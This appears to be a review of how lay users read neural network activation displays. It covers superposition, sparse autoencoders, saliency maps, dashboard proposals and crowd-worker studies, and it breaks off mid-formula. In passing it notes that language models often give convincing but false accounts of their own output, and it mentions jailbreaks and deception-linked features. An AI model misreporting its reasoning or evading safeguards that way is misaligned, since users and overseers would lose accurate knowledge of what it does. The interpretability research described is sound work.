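# How lay users understand neural network internals from activation visualisations

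## What an activation display shows

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many stages of simple arithmetic. An activation visualisation shows some of the numbers the network computes in between for a given input, as glowing dots, coloured words, patches of warm colour on a photograph, dials or lists. Researchers make these pictures to find out what a network has learned and to debug it. People who have never built a network also see them, but it is much less certain what these viewers take from the pictures, and especially whether they become better or worse at predicting what the network will do.

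A lay user is a person with no training in machine learning. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) use a broader category in their survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, "non-experts", who typically know nothing about deep learning but may have a technical background. Experimenters also define the term differently, so a finding about lay users always depends on who took part in the study. Lay people see activation displays in teaching tools such as TensorFlow Playground, a web page where visitors train a small network by clicking instead of programming, and in public feature browsers such as Neuronpedia, which lets anyone look through the internals of several language models. They also see them in AI laboratories' research posts and explanatory videos.

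### Units, layers and activations

A unit, or neuron, is the smallest part of a network that a display can show. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight set during training, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks, this function replaces negative sums with zero. Its output is the unit's activation for that input.

A display that colours units by their activation can show a unit in the same shade for different inputs. For example, a unit with inputs a and b might compute max(0, 2a − b − 0.5). Its activation is 1.5 for the inputs (1, 0), where the sum is 2 − 0 − 0.5, and also for (2, 2), where the sum is 4 − 2 − 0.5. When the unit is dark, the display also omits how far the sum fell below zero. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, 3) produce sums of −1.5 and −3.5, but the activation is zero for both.

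A layer is a group of units at the same stage of the computation. If a second unit beside the one above computes max(0, b − 0.5), the layer produces (1.5, 0) for the input (1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) for the input (2, 2). The original unit outputs 1.5 for both inputs, but the layer's full list of outputs, called its activation vector, distinguishes them. Much of the trouble with reading displays arises because the information in a layer lies in the whole vector, while a viewer usually looks at one entry.

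### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

Viewers want to know what an activation means. Researchers describe this meaning in terms of features, which are patterns the network responds to, such as a left-facing curve, a dog's snout or words of praise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some units in the models they studied correspond to a single feature, but that this seems rare in large language models. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of program code and proper names.

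The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across many units and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were frequently present, the network kept the two most important, each on its own axis, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap is workable when features are rare because they seldom occur together and interfere with each other.

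Neighbouring directions in the regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Suppose that one of them lies along the horizontal axis and that the input contains only the feature for its upper neighbour, at strength 1. The two stored numbers are then about 0.31 and 0.95, so a display of them would have one faint light and one bright light, even though the input contains a single feature. The horizontal number rises for three of the five features, so anyone who named it after one of them would be wrong about the other two.

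Researchers have not settled how far this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat superposition as a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had enough units for all its features. It is well established, however, that a unit's strongest response need not be its only one, and this matters more than the cause to someone reading a display.

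In some layers, single units have no special significance. The main stream of a transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, is a running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could scramble the numbers in such a list by a fixed linear rule and undo the scrambling in the weights that read them. Every number would change, but the model would behave identically. A unit-by-unit display of such a layer could therefore look completely different for two models that always give the same answers.

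Researchers respond by measuring directions instead of units. They calculate a feature's strength by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the products. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation vector (1.5, 0) gives a strength of 0.9, and (1.5, 1.5) gives 2.1.

### Sparse autoencoders

Someone still has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the network under study as a few active features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of feature activations z:

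z = σ(Wh + b)

W and b are numbers that the SAE learns, and σ is a step that sets all but the larger values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the original vector from the dictionary D, which holds one direction for each feature:

ĥ = Dz

Training pushes ĥ towards h while it keeps z sparse. One common version imposes a hard limit on the number of entries that may differ from zero:

‖z‖₀ ≤ k

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers commonly set k between 32 and 150; other versions have no fixed limit and penalise large totals in z instead.

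In the pentagon example, an encoder could take the dot product of the two stored numbers with each of the five directions. It would get 1 for the feature that is present, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If it then subtracted 0.4 from each result and replaced negatives with zero, it would leave 0.6 and four zeros. The display would show one active feature, which represents the input better than the two stored numbers, 0.31 and 0.95.

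SAE features are often easier to interpret than raw units, but this apparent clarity is partly a product of the method. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a dictionary can meet every formal condition (many features, few active at once, directions nearly at right angles) without containing a single feature that a person would recognise. Barez and colleagues add that two SAEs with different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, so a feature browser shows only one of several possible sets of features for the same model. They also describe absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay at zero on the word "short" because a feature for "short" activates instead. A viewer who saw that the S feature was inactive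 would wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the letter.

### The kinds of display

Most displays report on a single input. The oldest and most familiar is the diagram of lit-up units, which draws units as dots and weights as lines between them. Hohman and colleagues describe one in which the user draws a digit by hand and the diagram fills with the activations that the drawing produces. This works for small networks. In large ones the lines pile up into what the survey calls "hairball" pictures, and the designer has to choose what to leave out. The choice can be drastic. Koop (2021), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, a set of university lecture slides, reproduces a Google interface for an image classifier that displays three channels per layer out of roughly 500. (A channel is one unit applied at every position of an image.)

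An activation heatmap shows where in the input one feature responds. For a photograph, it lays a channel's activations over the picture as a grid of warmer and cooler patches; for text, it colours the background of each word or character. The colours depend on a scale, which is easy to overlook. Before asking a language model to describe a feature, Chiaburu and colleagues convert the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with negative values set to 0 and the feature's own maximum set to 10. On a heatmap scaled this way, full colour would mean an activation close to the feature's maximum, so two equally bright features could have very different raw activations.

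Two other kinds of display are used mainly for language models. One lists words for each layer using the logit lens, a method that turns the model's state at an intermediate layer into the words it is closest to. The other, a trait gauge, shows a trait score, which is a number for a behaviour such as flattery. Designers calculate the score from the activations along one direction, using the same multiply-and-add step as above. The gauge therefore reduces thousands of numbers to one and labels it with an everyday word.

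Other displays summarise what makes a feature respond, independent of the current input. Top-activating examples are the dataset inputs that produce the feature's highest activations. To find them, one runs the dataset through the network and ranks the inputs by activation. A synthetic feature visualisation uses no dataset examples. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the image in small steps that each raise the chosen unit's activation. A pattern emerges after perhaps two thousand steps.

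These two methods can give different answers about the same unit. Koop's slides reproduce several cases from a 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. For one unit, the top-activating photographs suggest baseballs, while the synthetic image suggests stripes. Other units could be responding to animal faces or just snouts, or to clouds or just fluffiness. Olah and his co-authors argued that the synthetic image is the better guide because it separates what drives the unit from what often accompanies it in photographs. However, without constraints, the optimisation produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures, and the finished image reflects those constraints as well as the unit.

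Both methods also concentrate on what activates a unit most strongly. If the ten strongest examples for a polysemantic unit were all cats, a viewer would not see that it also responds to other things. Olah and his co-authors encountered this problem when they optimised several dissimilar images at once for one unit and got cats, foxes and also cars.

### Saliency maps answer another question

A saliency map looks much like an activation heatmap, since both are coloured overlays on the input. It estimates which parts of the input influenced the output. The classic method, as Barez and colleagues explain, works backwards from the output to calculate how sensitive it is to each pixel. An activation heatmap is computed forwards from the input to one internal feature, so it doesn't depend on the network's output.

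An example in Koop's slides, again from Olah's group, shows the difference between a channel's activation and its contribution to a label's score. The network chooses between "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" for a photograph that contains both animals. One channel contributes 1.22 to the Labrador score and −0.40 to the cat score, but its activation is the same in both calculations. A heatmap of the channel's activation would therefore look the same for either label, while a saliency map has to be drawn for one label or the other.

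Barez and colleagues report that different saliency methods can produce substantially different maps for the same prediction, and that some maps barely change when the network's parameters change. Saliency maps and activation displays show different things, so experiments on saliency maps are only indirect evidence about activation displays, even if the two look alike to participants.

### Three beliefs a viewer may form

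An activation display may lead a viewer to form beliefs about what a feature responds to, what the model uses to decide, or how the model will behave on new kinds of input. Viewers can easily move from one belief to the next, though each requires further evidence. For example, a viewer who sees the word "flattery" beside a full gauge may conclude that a tendency to flatter is influencing the model, and then expect flattery in the next conversation too.

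A small network with three units shows why. Two are the units from above, with activations u = max(0, 2a − b − 0.5) and v = max(0, b − 0.5). The third has activation w = max(0, a − 5), and the network's output is 3v − 10w. In all the training inputs, a lies between 0 and 3.

A patient viewer could correctly work out from examples that u responds when twice a exceeds b by more than 0.5. This would not explain the output, because u has no connection to it. For the inputs (1, 0), u has an activation of 1.5, but forcing it to zero would leave the output unchanged. To learn what the model uses, one has to change activations and watch the output. Doing so on the training inputs would correctly show that, for those inputs, v controls the output and w has no effect, since w is always zero. For the inputs (6, 2), v is 1.5, so the viewer would expect an output of 4.5, but w rises to 1 and the output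 is −5.5.

For real models, testing a belief about what a feature responds to requires many inputs, including some that should not activate it. Chiaburu and colleagues built such a test for image networks. A language model receives descriptions of image patches, with their activations, from five images that strongly activate a feature, and writes an explanation of what they have in common. The same model or another one then uses that explanation to predict the activations in five more strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This score did not correlate with any of the standard measures of SAE quality, and those measures did not correlate with one another either. At least for images, there is therefore no agreed measure for even this most basic step.

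An activation display can suggest what a model uses, but it cannot establish it, because correlation does not establish cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request. If certain activations in a layer are high whenever the model refuses, an observer can read refusal from that layer. This does not show that the layer produces the refusal, since something earlier in the network could cause both. Finding out whether it does requires an intervention, which a display alone does not include. One such intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes.

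Experts also blur this line. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that the wording of roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable results. For example, Barez and colleagues define a "feature" as something that must affect the model's behaviour, whereas Joshi and colleagues use the word for any subspace of a layer's activations and treat what that subspace means as something still to be shown. This vocabulary reaches the public in captions and feature labels.

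Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs it was not trained on, especially new kinds of input. Even a successful intervention is limited evidence of it. Joshi and colleagues write that if changing an activation makes a chatbot refuse the prompts in a test set, it does not follow that the same change will work against novel jailbreaks, which are new prompts devised to get around a model's safeguards. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question, and classifiers of activations that failed on new kinds of input. A lay user who forms a belief about generalisation has gone well beyond what the display shows, but the belief is easy to check by asking the user to predict how the model will respond to an input unlike those on display and then running the model.

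## Three views of what displays do for lay users

Researchers who agree on how activation displays work still disagree about what the displays do for people. Some expect a display to give ordinary users real access to a system they depend on (the access view). Others think a good picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not the picture is accurate (the persuasion view). Still others think a display only suggests guesses, and that viewers learn something when they can test a guess by changing the model's activations, with guidance and a clear statement of what the test can show (the intervention view). These names are shorthand, and several of the researchers below accept parts of more than one view.

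### Access: a gauge for a chatbot

*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) argues that a chatbot should have a dashboard beside the conversation that shows parts of the network's internal state in real time. The paper compares this dashboard to a car's fuel gauge and an oven's thermometer, which exist because people use a machine more safely when they know something about its internal state.

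They conjecture that neural networks contain interpretable models of the things they deal with, and that a dashboard should show these models. As evidence they cite a language model trained only on transcripts of Othello games, in which researchers found a representation of the board. The touchscreen in a Tesla already displays a model of this kind, the road as the system has inferred it, although engineers built that model deliberately. The proposal requires only a few readable internal quantities that have a general effect on behaviour, even if the rest of the network is memorised statistics that nobody can interpret.

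"The System Model and the User Model" suggests that two internal models would be useful to display in almost any conversation. The User Model is the network's representation of the person using it. The System Model is its representation of itself, meaning any internal feature connected with its overall behaviour, not self-awareness. Portuguese can reveal the User Model because speakers often have to choose a grammatical gender for the person they are addressing. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms while helping a user choose clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. In English, the same assumption could shape the advice without showing in the grammar. The paper gives the example of a 53-year-old in London, who would want to know if the advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland. For the System Model, it proposes an indicator of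 whether the chatbot is producing fiction or fact, and a warning when features linked to deception become active.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a working display of the User Model that takes its readings from the chatbot's activations. The paper rejects asking the chatbot what it assumes, because language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own output.

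Those readings would also be imperfect, which Viégas and Wattenberg consider a reason to show them. While a Tesla waits at a traffic light, the cars on its screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road can be wrong. A gauge that wavered between "adult" and "child" would similarly prompt the user to clear up the confusion. Chen and colleagues add that early fuel gauges swung wildly as the car moved, but drivers could still use them to tell whether they had any fuel.

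Viégas and Wattenberg are more cautious about which readings to show. For example, a programmer might feel insulted by the system's estimate of their skill, even if it was correct. They also prefer plain dials to cartoon faces, because a face implies more than the data justify and a dial reminds the user that the system is a machine.

*Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) extends the argument from monitoring to control. Researchers can often change a model's output predictably by changing the representations they have found, so a gauge that displays a representation could also let users adjust it. Dashboards could also help with regulation, much as speedometers help with speed limits, because a society whose members never see inside AI systems will struggle to agree on limits for them. *AI Dashboard Design*, a 2024 talk by Viégas, makes the strongest claim, that research on network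 internals can make networks safer and more effective only if lay users have access to it as well as experts.

In 2023 Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had no specific evidence of either model in a large system. Chen and colleagues have since supplied some of this evidence by reading estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an open model's activations. The comparison with a fuel gauge is still incomplete. A fuel gauge is useful because its maker checked it against a tank and drivers know what an empty tank means for their journey. A gauge labelled "sycophancy" would need an equivalent check, and users would need to know what a high reading implied.

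### Wanting to know in advance

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applies the same idea to people who design their own chatbots. These designers write a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's character, and usually discover its effect only by talking to the chatbot. An instruction to be supportive may produce a chatbot that never challenges harmful ideas, and the problem may appear only in particular conversations. Karny and colleagues therefore calculate trait scores from the system prompt and show them before the first conversation. They describe users without such a display as "essentially operating blind" and suggest that chatbots could carry a standard disclosure, like the nutritional label on food.

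Informed consent rests on the similar idea that people should know the foreseeable risks of something before they accept it. A display can support consent only if users see it before they choose, the scores are accurate, and users understand them. Showing the scores before the first conversation meets the first condition, but evidence is needed that the other two are met.

Karny and colleagues also take their participants' enthusiasm as a sign that people without technical training want this information, contrary to the assumption that it would overwhelm them. In their experiment, participants who saw the display reported more trust in their chatbot than those who did not, but they revised it no more often and felt no better able to predict it. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, and a single session too short, to show a benefit.

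### Persuasion: the feeling of understanding

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tell researchers to distrust enthusiasm for a display. They argue that a vivid graphic that misrepresents a network can still give viewers a strong feeling that they understand it, and that their field has relied too much on this feeling. They advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture seems.

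One reason is that networks work in far more dimensions than anyone can picture, and intuitions from familiar spaces can fail there. Leavitt and Morcos use the bell curve as an example. In one dimension, most values lie near the centre, and in two dimensions the curve becomes a hill with its peak in the middle. The hill is a poor guide to high dimensions, where points drawn from the curve form something like a soap bubble, with almost nothing near the centre. For a list of d independent numbers from a standard bell curve, the squared distance from the centre averages d, so the typical distance is close to √d. With 1,000 numbers, this is about 31.6, and nearly all such lists lie within 2 of that distance.

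People respond to this difficulty by concentrating on single units because these are easier to think about. A picture of one unit then encourages them to assume that the picture is typical of the unit's behaviour, that the unit handles a distinct part of the network's task, and that the unit is typical of the whole network. Leavitt and Morcos show how these assumptions can fail. In an example they take from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, a unit responds most strongly to images of random static, but the method meant to generate its ideal input may produce a plain grey square.

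The assumption about a unit's role failed in a well-known case. Researchers had found a unit in a text-predicting network that tracked sentiment (whether a text was positive or negative). When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it in 2019, the network still detected sentiment almost as well. Viégas and Wattenberg cite the same study as evidence that single units can represent high-level concepts. Both readings can be right, because a unit can track sentiment without having much influence on the output.

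Saliency maps can seem sensible even when they have little to do with the network's decision. Some closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the network. Edges attract people's attention anyway, so a map that highlights them looks right.

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to make claims that an experiment could prove wrong. The claim that selective neurons are the foundation of a network can't be tested, because "foundation" is too vague. The claim that some neurons respond selectively to curves is testable but weak, since such neurons might exist without doing anything important. A display by itself supports only this weak claim. A strong claim predicts the result of an intervention, for example that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and that removing the most selective ones will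 lower it most.

They consider intuition essential as a starting point. They were writing for researchers, and the experiments on people in their case studies tested saliency maps, so extending their argument to lay users who see activations is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because lay users have fewer ways to check a picture that seems clear to them.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, make the warning more exact for synthetic feature visualisations. They call a method unreliable if one can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. Their formal definition describes the converse failure, in which the method produces the same picture for two units that behave differently. This failure is more serious for viewers, who have to infer the behaviour from the picture. They altered networks so that the pictures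 showed arbitrary patterns, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. They still consider feature visualisations useful and hope that their work will lead to more reliable ones.

### Intervention: opening a seam

If untested claims are the problem, one remedy is to let viewers test them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without a background in machine learning research use the logit lens, which shows what a model represents, and activation patching, which tests what it uses.

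Their case for opening the model to lay users draws on the idea of seams, from research on interactive systems. A seam is a perceivable boundary between parts of a system. The computer scientist Mark Weiser argued for "beautiful seams" rather than the seamless systems designers often try to make, and Matthew Chalmers and colleagues developed this into a practice of revealing some seams on purpose. Sarah Inman and David Ribes later observed that no system reveals everything, so designers always choose which boundaries to reveal.

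A chat window hides a seam by showing the reply as a single finished text. The model actually makes a prediction at every position in the input and runs again for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it adds. Lincroft and colleagues take a rule from Chalmers and Areti Galani that designers should reveal a seam when the user's task is to understand or change the underlying mechanism, and should use a representation that is robust, simple and flexible to manipulate. A gauge that people can only read does not meet this standard because they cannot manipulate it.

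PatchLens is meant to meet it by letting people manipulate the same words they read. A user enters two prompts with the same wording, one about where the Eiffel Tower is and the other about where the Colosseum is. Both stop just before the name of the city. Each prompt produces a grid of words, with a row for every token and a column for every layer. In the Eiffel Tower grid, the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 has "France" as its top word and "Paris" as its third. This suggests that the cell contains information about the tower's location, but not that the model uses it. If the user then drags the cell onto the same layer of the Colosseum grid, the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

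Lincroft and colleagues think lay users need more than the ability to intervene. The two prompts must differ as little as possible, each must lead to a predictable one-token answer, and a stray space at the end of a prompt can change the prediction. A patch that has no effect helps a researcher rule out places where the information might be, but a beginner cannot tell this result from a broken tool. Lincroft and colleagues therefore start users on worked examples with known results, citing research on learning from simulations in which unguided learners reliably did worse than guided ones.

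Users also need to know the limits of a result. The Eiffel Tower example shows that one activation was enough to change one answer, but not that the information is stored only there or that the same place matters for other prompts. Since the result itself doesn't indicate these limits, Lincroft and colleagues want them explained next to it.

One difficulty with the intervention view is that users must learn to read a grid of layers and tokens before they can use it to learn about the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) accepts that intervention-based methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, but adds that changing one proposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, which leaves the feature's role unclear. A user might therefore see the expected effect and still have the wrong explanation. Users can also change the model without checking any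 prediction about it, for example by turning down a dashboard setting until they like the answer.

### Where the views part

To test fairly whether people can tell what a feature responds to, researchers could show them a display and ask which new inputs will activate the feature, including some that resemble the displayed examples but should not activate it. Accurate answers from people who had only looked at the display would favour the access view. Confident but wrong answers would favour the persuasion view. If people did poorly at first but well after trying their own inputs, this would support the intervention view.

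Without involving users, researchers can study whether a display reflects what the network computes. They can change the displayed quantity and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. Consistent effects across many kinds of input would support the access view. It would support the persuasion view if very different computations produced the same picture, or if removing a prominent feature made no difference. Effects that held for some prompts but not others would favour the intervention view, because users would have to find out where a reading applied.

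The most direct way to test whether a display helps people predict a model is to compare people who see the display with people who see only ordinary inputs and outputs, and ask both groups to predict the model's behaviour on a new kind of input. If a read-only display improved predictions, the access view would be right and the intervention view too strict. If it raised confidence but not accuracy, the persuasion view would be right. If predictions improved only among people who could intervene, and who had guidance and a statement of scope, the result would favour the intervention view.

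All three views allow for displays to increase trust, so an increase alone does not decide between them. A more informative test is whether people's trust follows the model's reliability. The access view predicts that an accurate display will lower people's trust in an unreliable model and raise it in a reliable one. If a scrambled display raised trust as much as an accurate one, this would be strong evidence for the persuasion view. The intervention view would gain support if people adjusted their trust correctly only after testing the model themselves.

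To find out what people learn and which parts of the tool help them learn it, experimenters would have to keep the display the same and separately vary the ability to intervene, the guidance and the statement of scope. If people learned as much from the display alone, the additions would be unnecessary, as the access view implies. If they understood more with the additions, that would support the intervention view. If they only felt that they understood more, with or without the additions, the persuasion view would apply to interactive tools as well.

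Even if the results on all of these questions were disappointing, someone might still argue for access on the grounds that people are entitled to know how a chatbot represents them, whether or not knowing this helps them predict its behaviour. Experiments cannot settle that claim, but they can show whether a particular display gives people that knowledge or a false impression.

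## Can lay users tell what a feature responds to?

Of the three beliefs a viewer may form, the belief about what a feature responds to is the easiest to check, because anyone with the network can run it on a new image and read off the activation. Researchers have tested more than 2,500 people this way, nearly all of them crowd workers looking at networks that process photographs. People did well on the first tests, partly by using a shortcut, but their scores fell as the tests became stricter.

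### One trial of the standard test

In the standard test, a participant sees two panels of nine images with two new photographs between them. The images on the right activate one unit strongly, and those on the left activate it least. One of the new photographs also activates the unit strongly, and the other activates it very weakly. The participant picks the photograph that seems to belong with the right-hand panel and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing would be right half the time. If the right-hand panel showed a zebra, a barred gate and a striped shirt, and the left-hand panel showed clear skies and blank walls, most people would choose a photograph of a tiger over one of a snowfield.

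Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues devised this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) to find out whether synthetic feature visualisations help people. They used GoogLeNet, an early photograph classifier that Olah and his co-authors had also studied. Each unit was a whole channel, with its activation averaged over all positions in the image. Lay participants did not have to learn any of this. The experimenter told them that the images on the right were a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which new photograph would be another favourite.

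### Photographs help more than synthetic images

In the first experiment, ten people who already knew about convolutional networks, the family of image networks that includes GoogLeNet, answered questions about 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time when the panels held synthetic images, 92% when they held photographs, and close to 50% without any panels. Photographs also made them more confident and, on the trials they got right, nearly four seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped more than the synthetic images.

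The second experiment included 13 lay people with no knowledge of convolutional networks, along with ten experts. Across both groups, participants scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images when they saw both full panels. Their scores fell to 73% and about 65% when they saw a single strongly activating image and had nothing to compare it with. Researchers often publish just one image per unit, so this condition is closer to what the public sees.

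The experiment found no significant difference between lay people and experts (p = 0.44). With groups this small, it could have missed a moderate difference, but a large advantage for experts seems unlikely. The task mostly requires ordinary visual matching, so lay people are at little disadvantage. For the same reason, a high score is weak evidence that someone understands the network.

The result for synthetic images counts against the argument by Olah and his co-authors that such images isolate what really drives a unit. One explanation is that the optimisation overshoots. The synthetic images activated their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so they showed people a response that no photograph produces. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early, at the level of the photographs, the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful. Borowski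 and colleagues defend testing synthetic images on photographs, which might seem unfair, on the grounds that people want to know how a network treats natural inputs. This is surely right for lay users, who will not be giving a classifier synthetic images.

Some units were much easier than others. People found a unit easy when its images shared a clear shape or object part, and hard when the images were varied or the common element was as small as an eye. For one unit, only four of the ten experts chose correctly with synthetic images but nine did with photographs, and for another it was the other way round. Accuracy was only slightly higher for units researchers picked because they looked clear than for units chosen at random.

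Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve, so they drew the test photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation range and told participants after every trial whether they had been right. Lay participants said this feedback helped them learn new strategies. Even so, Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised by correct choices and could not see how participants had made them.

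### Which part of the picture matters

People can sort photographs of dogs from photographs of cars without knowing whether a unit responds to the dogs' eyes, their heads or the grass they stand on. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether people could tell which part of a photograph affected a unit's activation, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a plain square hiding part of it. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy that they thought activated it more.

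Five groups of 50 crowd workers from English-speaking countries took this test, four with different kinds of reference images and one with none. Zimmermann and colleagues did not assume any knowledge of machine learning, so they wrote the instructions only in terms of images that a machine "favored". The group with synthetic images scored 67%. Three groups scored between 66% and 67%: one saw photographs, one saw a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch. The group with no reference images scored 60%.

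That last figure shows how well people can guess from the photograph alone. Two simple rules that ignore the unit, always keeping the main object visible or always keeping the patch with more variation, would each have scored 63%. The displays therefore improved accuracy by about seven percentage points over no display, and by about four over either rule.

Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The size of the square may partly explain them. Its sides were 40% as long as the image's, which is too large to separate an eye from the face around it, and people did better when the two positions differed more in their effect on the unit. Scores also varied widely among the 18 units. A unit that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern was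 easy, but scores for most units were close to chance or just above it.

Together, the two experiments suggest that people can recognise another image of the kind a unit responds to while having only a vague idea of what in the image it responds to. The occlusion test also does not support the claim that synthetic images better reveal the cause of a response, since ordinary photographs did just as well.

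### Bigger networks and less extreme images

GoogLeNet is small and old by current standards, and people might find larger networks easier to read. A network with more units has less need to pack several features into each one, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of humans. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the standard two-photograph test on nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, against GoogLeNet's 6.8 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

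More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit. With photographs as references, participants scored around 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and neither size, training data nor classification accuracy made a network more understandable. Participants again scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images for every network on which the researchers compared the two.

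The 80% score depended on the extreme test photographs. The 2023 study repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme ones. Accuracy dropped sharply even with photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still a very strong response, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic references, accuracy was close to chance once the test photographs were less extreme. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the repeated tests.

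A unit might respond to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down, in which case the reference images would be no guide to the test photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found one smooth peak with no separate cluster at the top. They take this as a sign that the harder photographs are a fair test. The check cannot fully rule out polysemantic units, because responses to two things could blend into one smooth distribution. Either way, someone who learns a unit from its top-activating examples learns about its rarest and strongest responses, and will often be wrong about the moderate ones that make up most of its activity.

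### Answering by elimination

Even the scores on extreme photographs overstate what people understood. In the 2020 experiments, a few participants said they sometimes worked backwards, choosing one photograph because the other plainly belonged with the left-hand panel. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people could do with this shortcut. In one of their examples, a unit's left-hand panel is full of corn. If one of the new photographs also shows corn, a participant can reject it without knowing what the unit responds to.

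A repeat of the 2023 test used two of its networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. The right-hand panel now contained almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants). The 2020 control condition could not have revealed this problem because it removed both panels.

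The shortcut also makes comparisons between networks unreliable. In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, so ResNet-50 looked slightly clearer. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own, which reverses the ranking.

It would be a mistake to make much of the new ranking, however. Each baseline has a margin of error of about two points, and the order depends on how one corrects for the shortcut. Suppose that on each trial a participant either understands the unit and answers correctly, or doesn't understand it and does as well as the people with the uninformative panel. The share of trials with real understanding is then

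(score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

which gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. With the assumed baseline of 50%, the same formula would have given 66% and 60%. The more important conclusion is therefore that raw scores exaggerate understanding, by an amount that differs from one network to another.

### Pointing and naming

To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two photographs. In their first test, localizability, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect a feature to respond. In the second, semanticity, participants describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In both tests, participants first see a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, each with an activation heatmap. The synthetic image comes from MACO, a newer method than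 the one Olah's group used.

The tests also use SAE features instead of single, often polysemantic units. Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on the final layer of each of six vision transformers. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and, for each network, selected the three features that contributed most to its classification of that photograph. Participants therefore judged features that appeared to matter for classification, whereas the earlier studies mostly sampled units at random.

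Of about 440 people recruited online, 377 passed the quality checks. All were native English speakers without reported visual impairments. The study did not screen out people with machine learning training, so "lay" here means members of the public who answered an advertisement, most of whom presumably had no such training.

Scoring a click takes some care, because a feature may respond at one small spot or over half the photograph. Let p be the proportion of the heatmap's pixels that are no brighter than the pixel the participant clicked, and let m be the same proportion for a pixel of average brightness. The score s is

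s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

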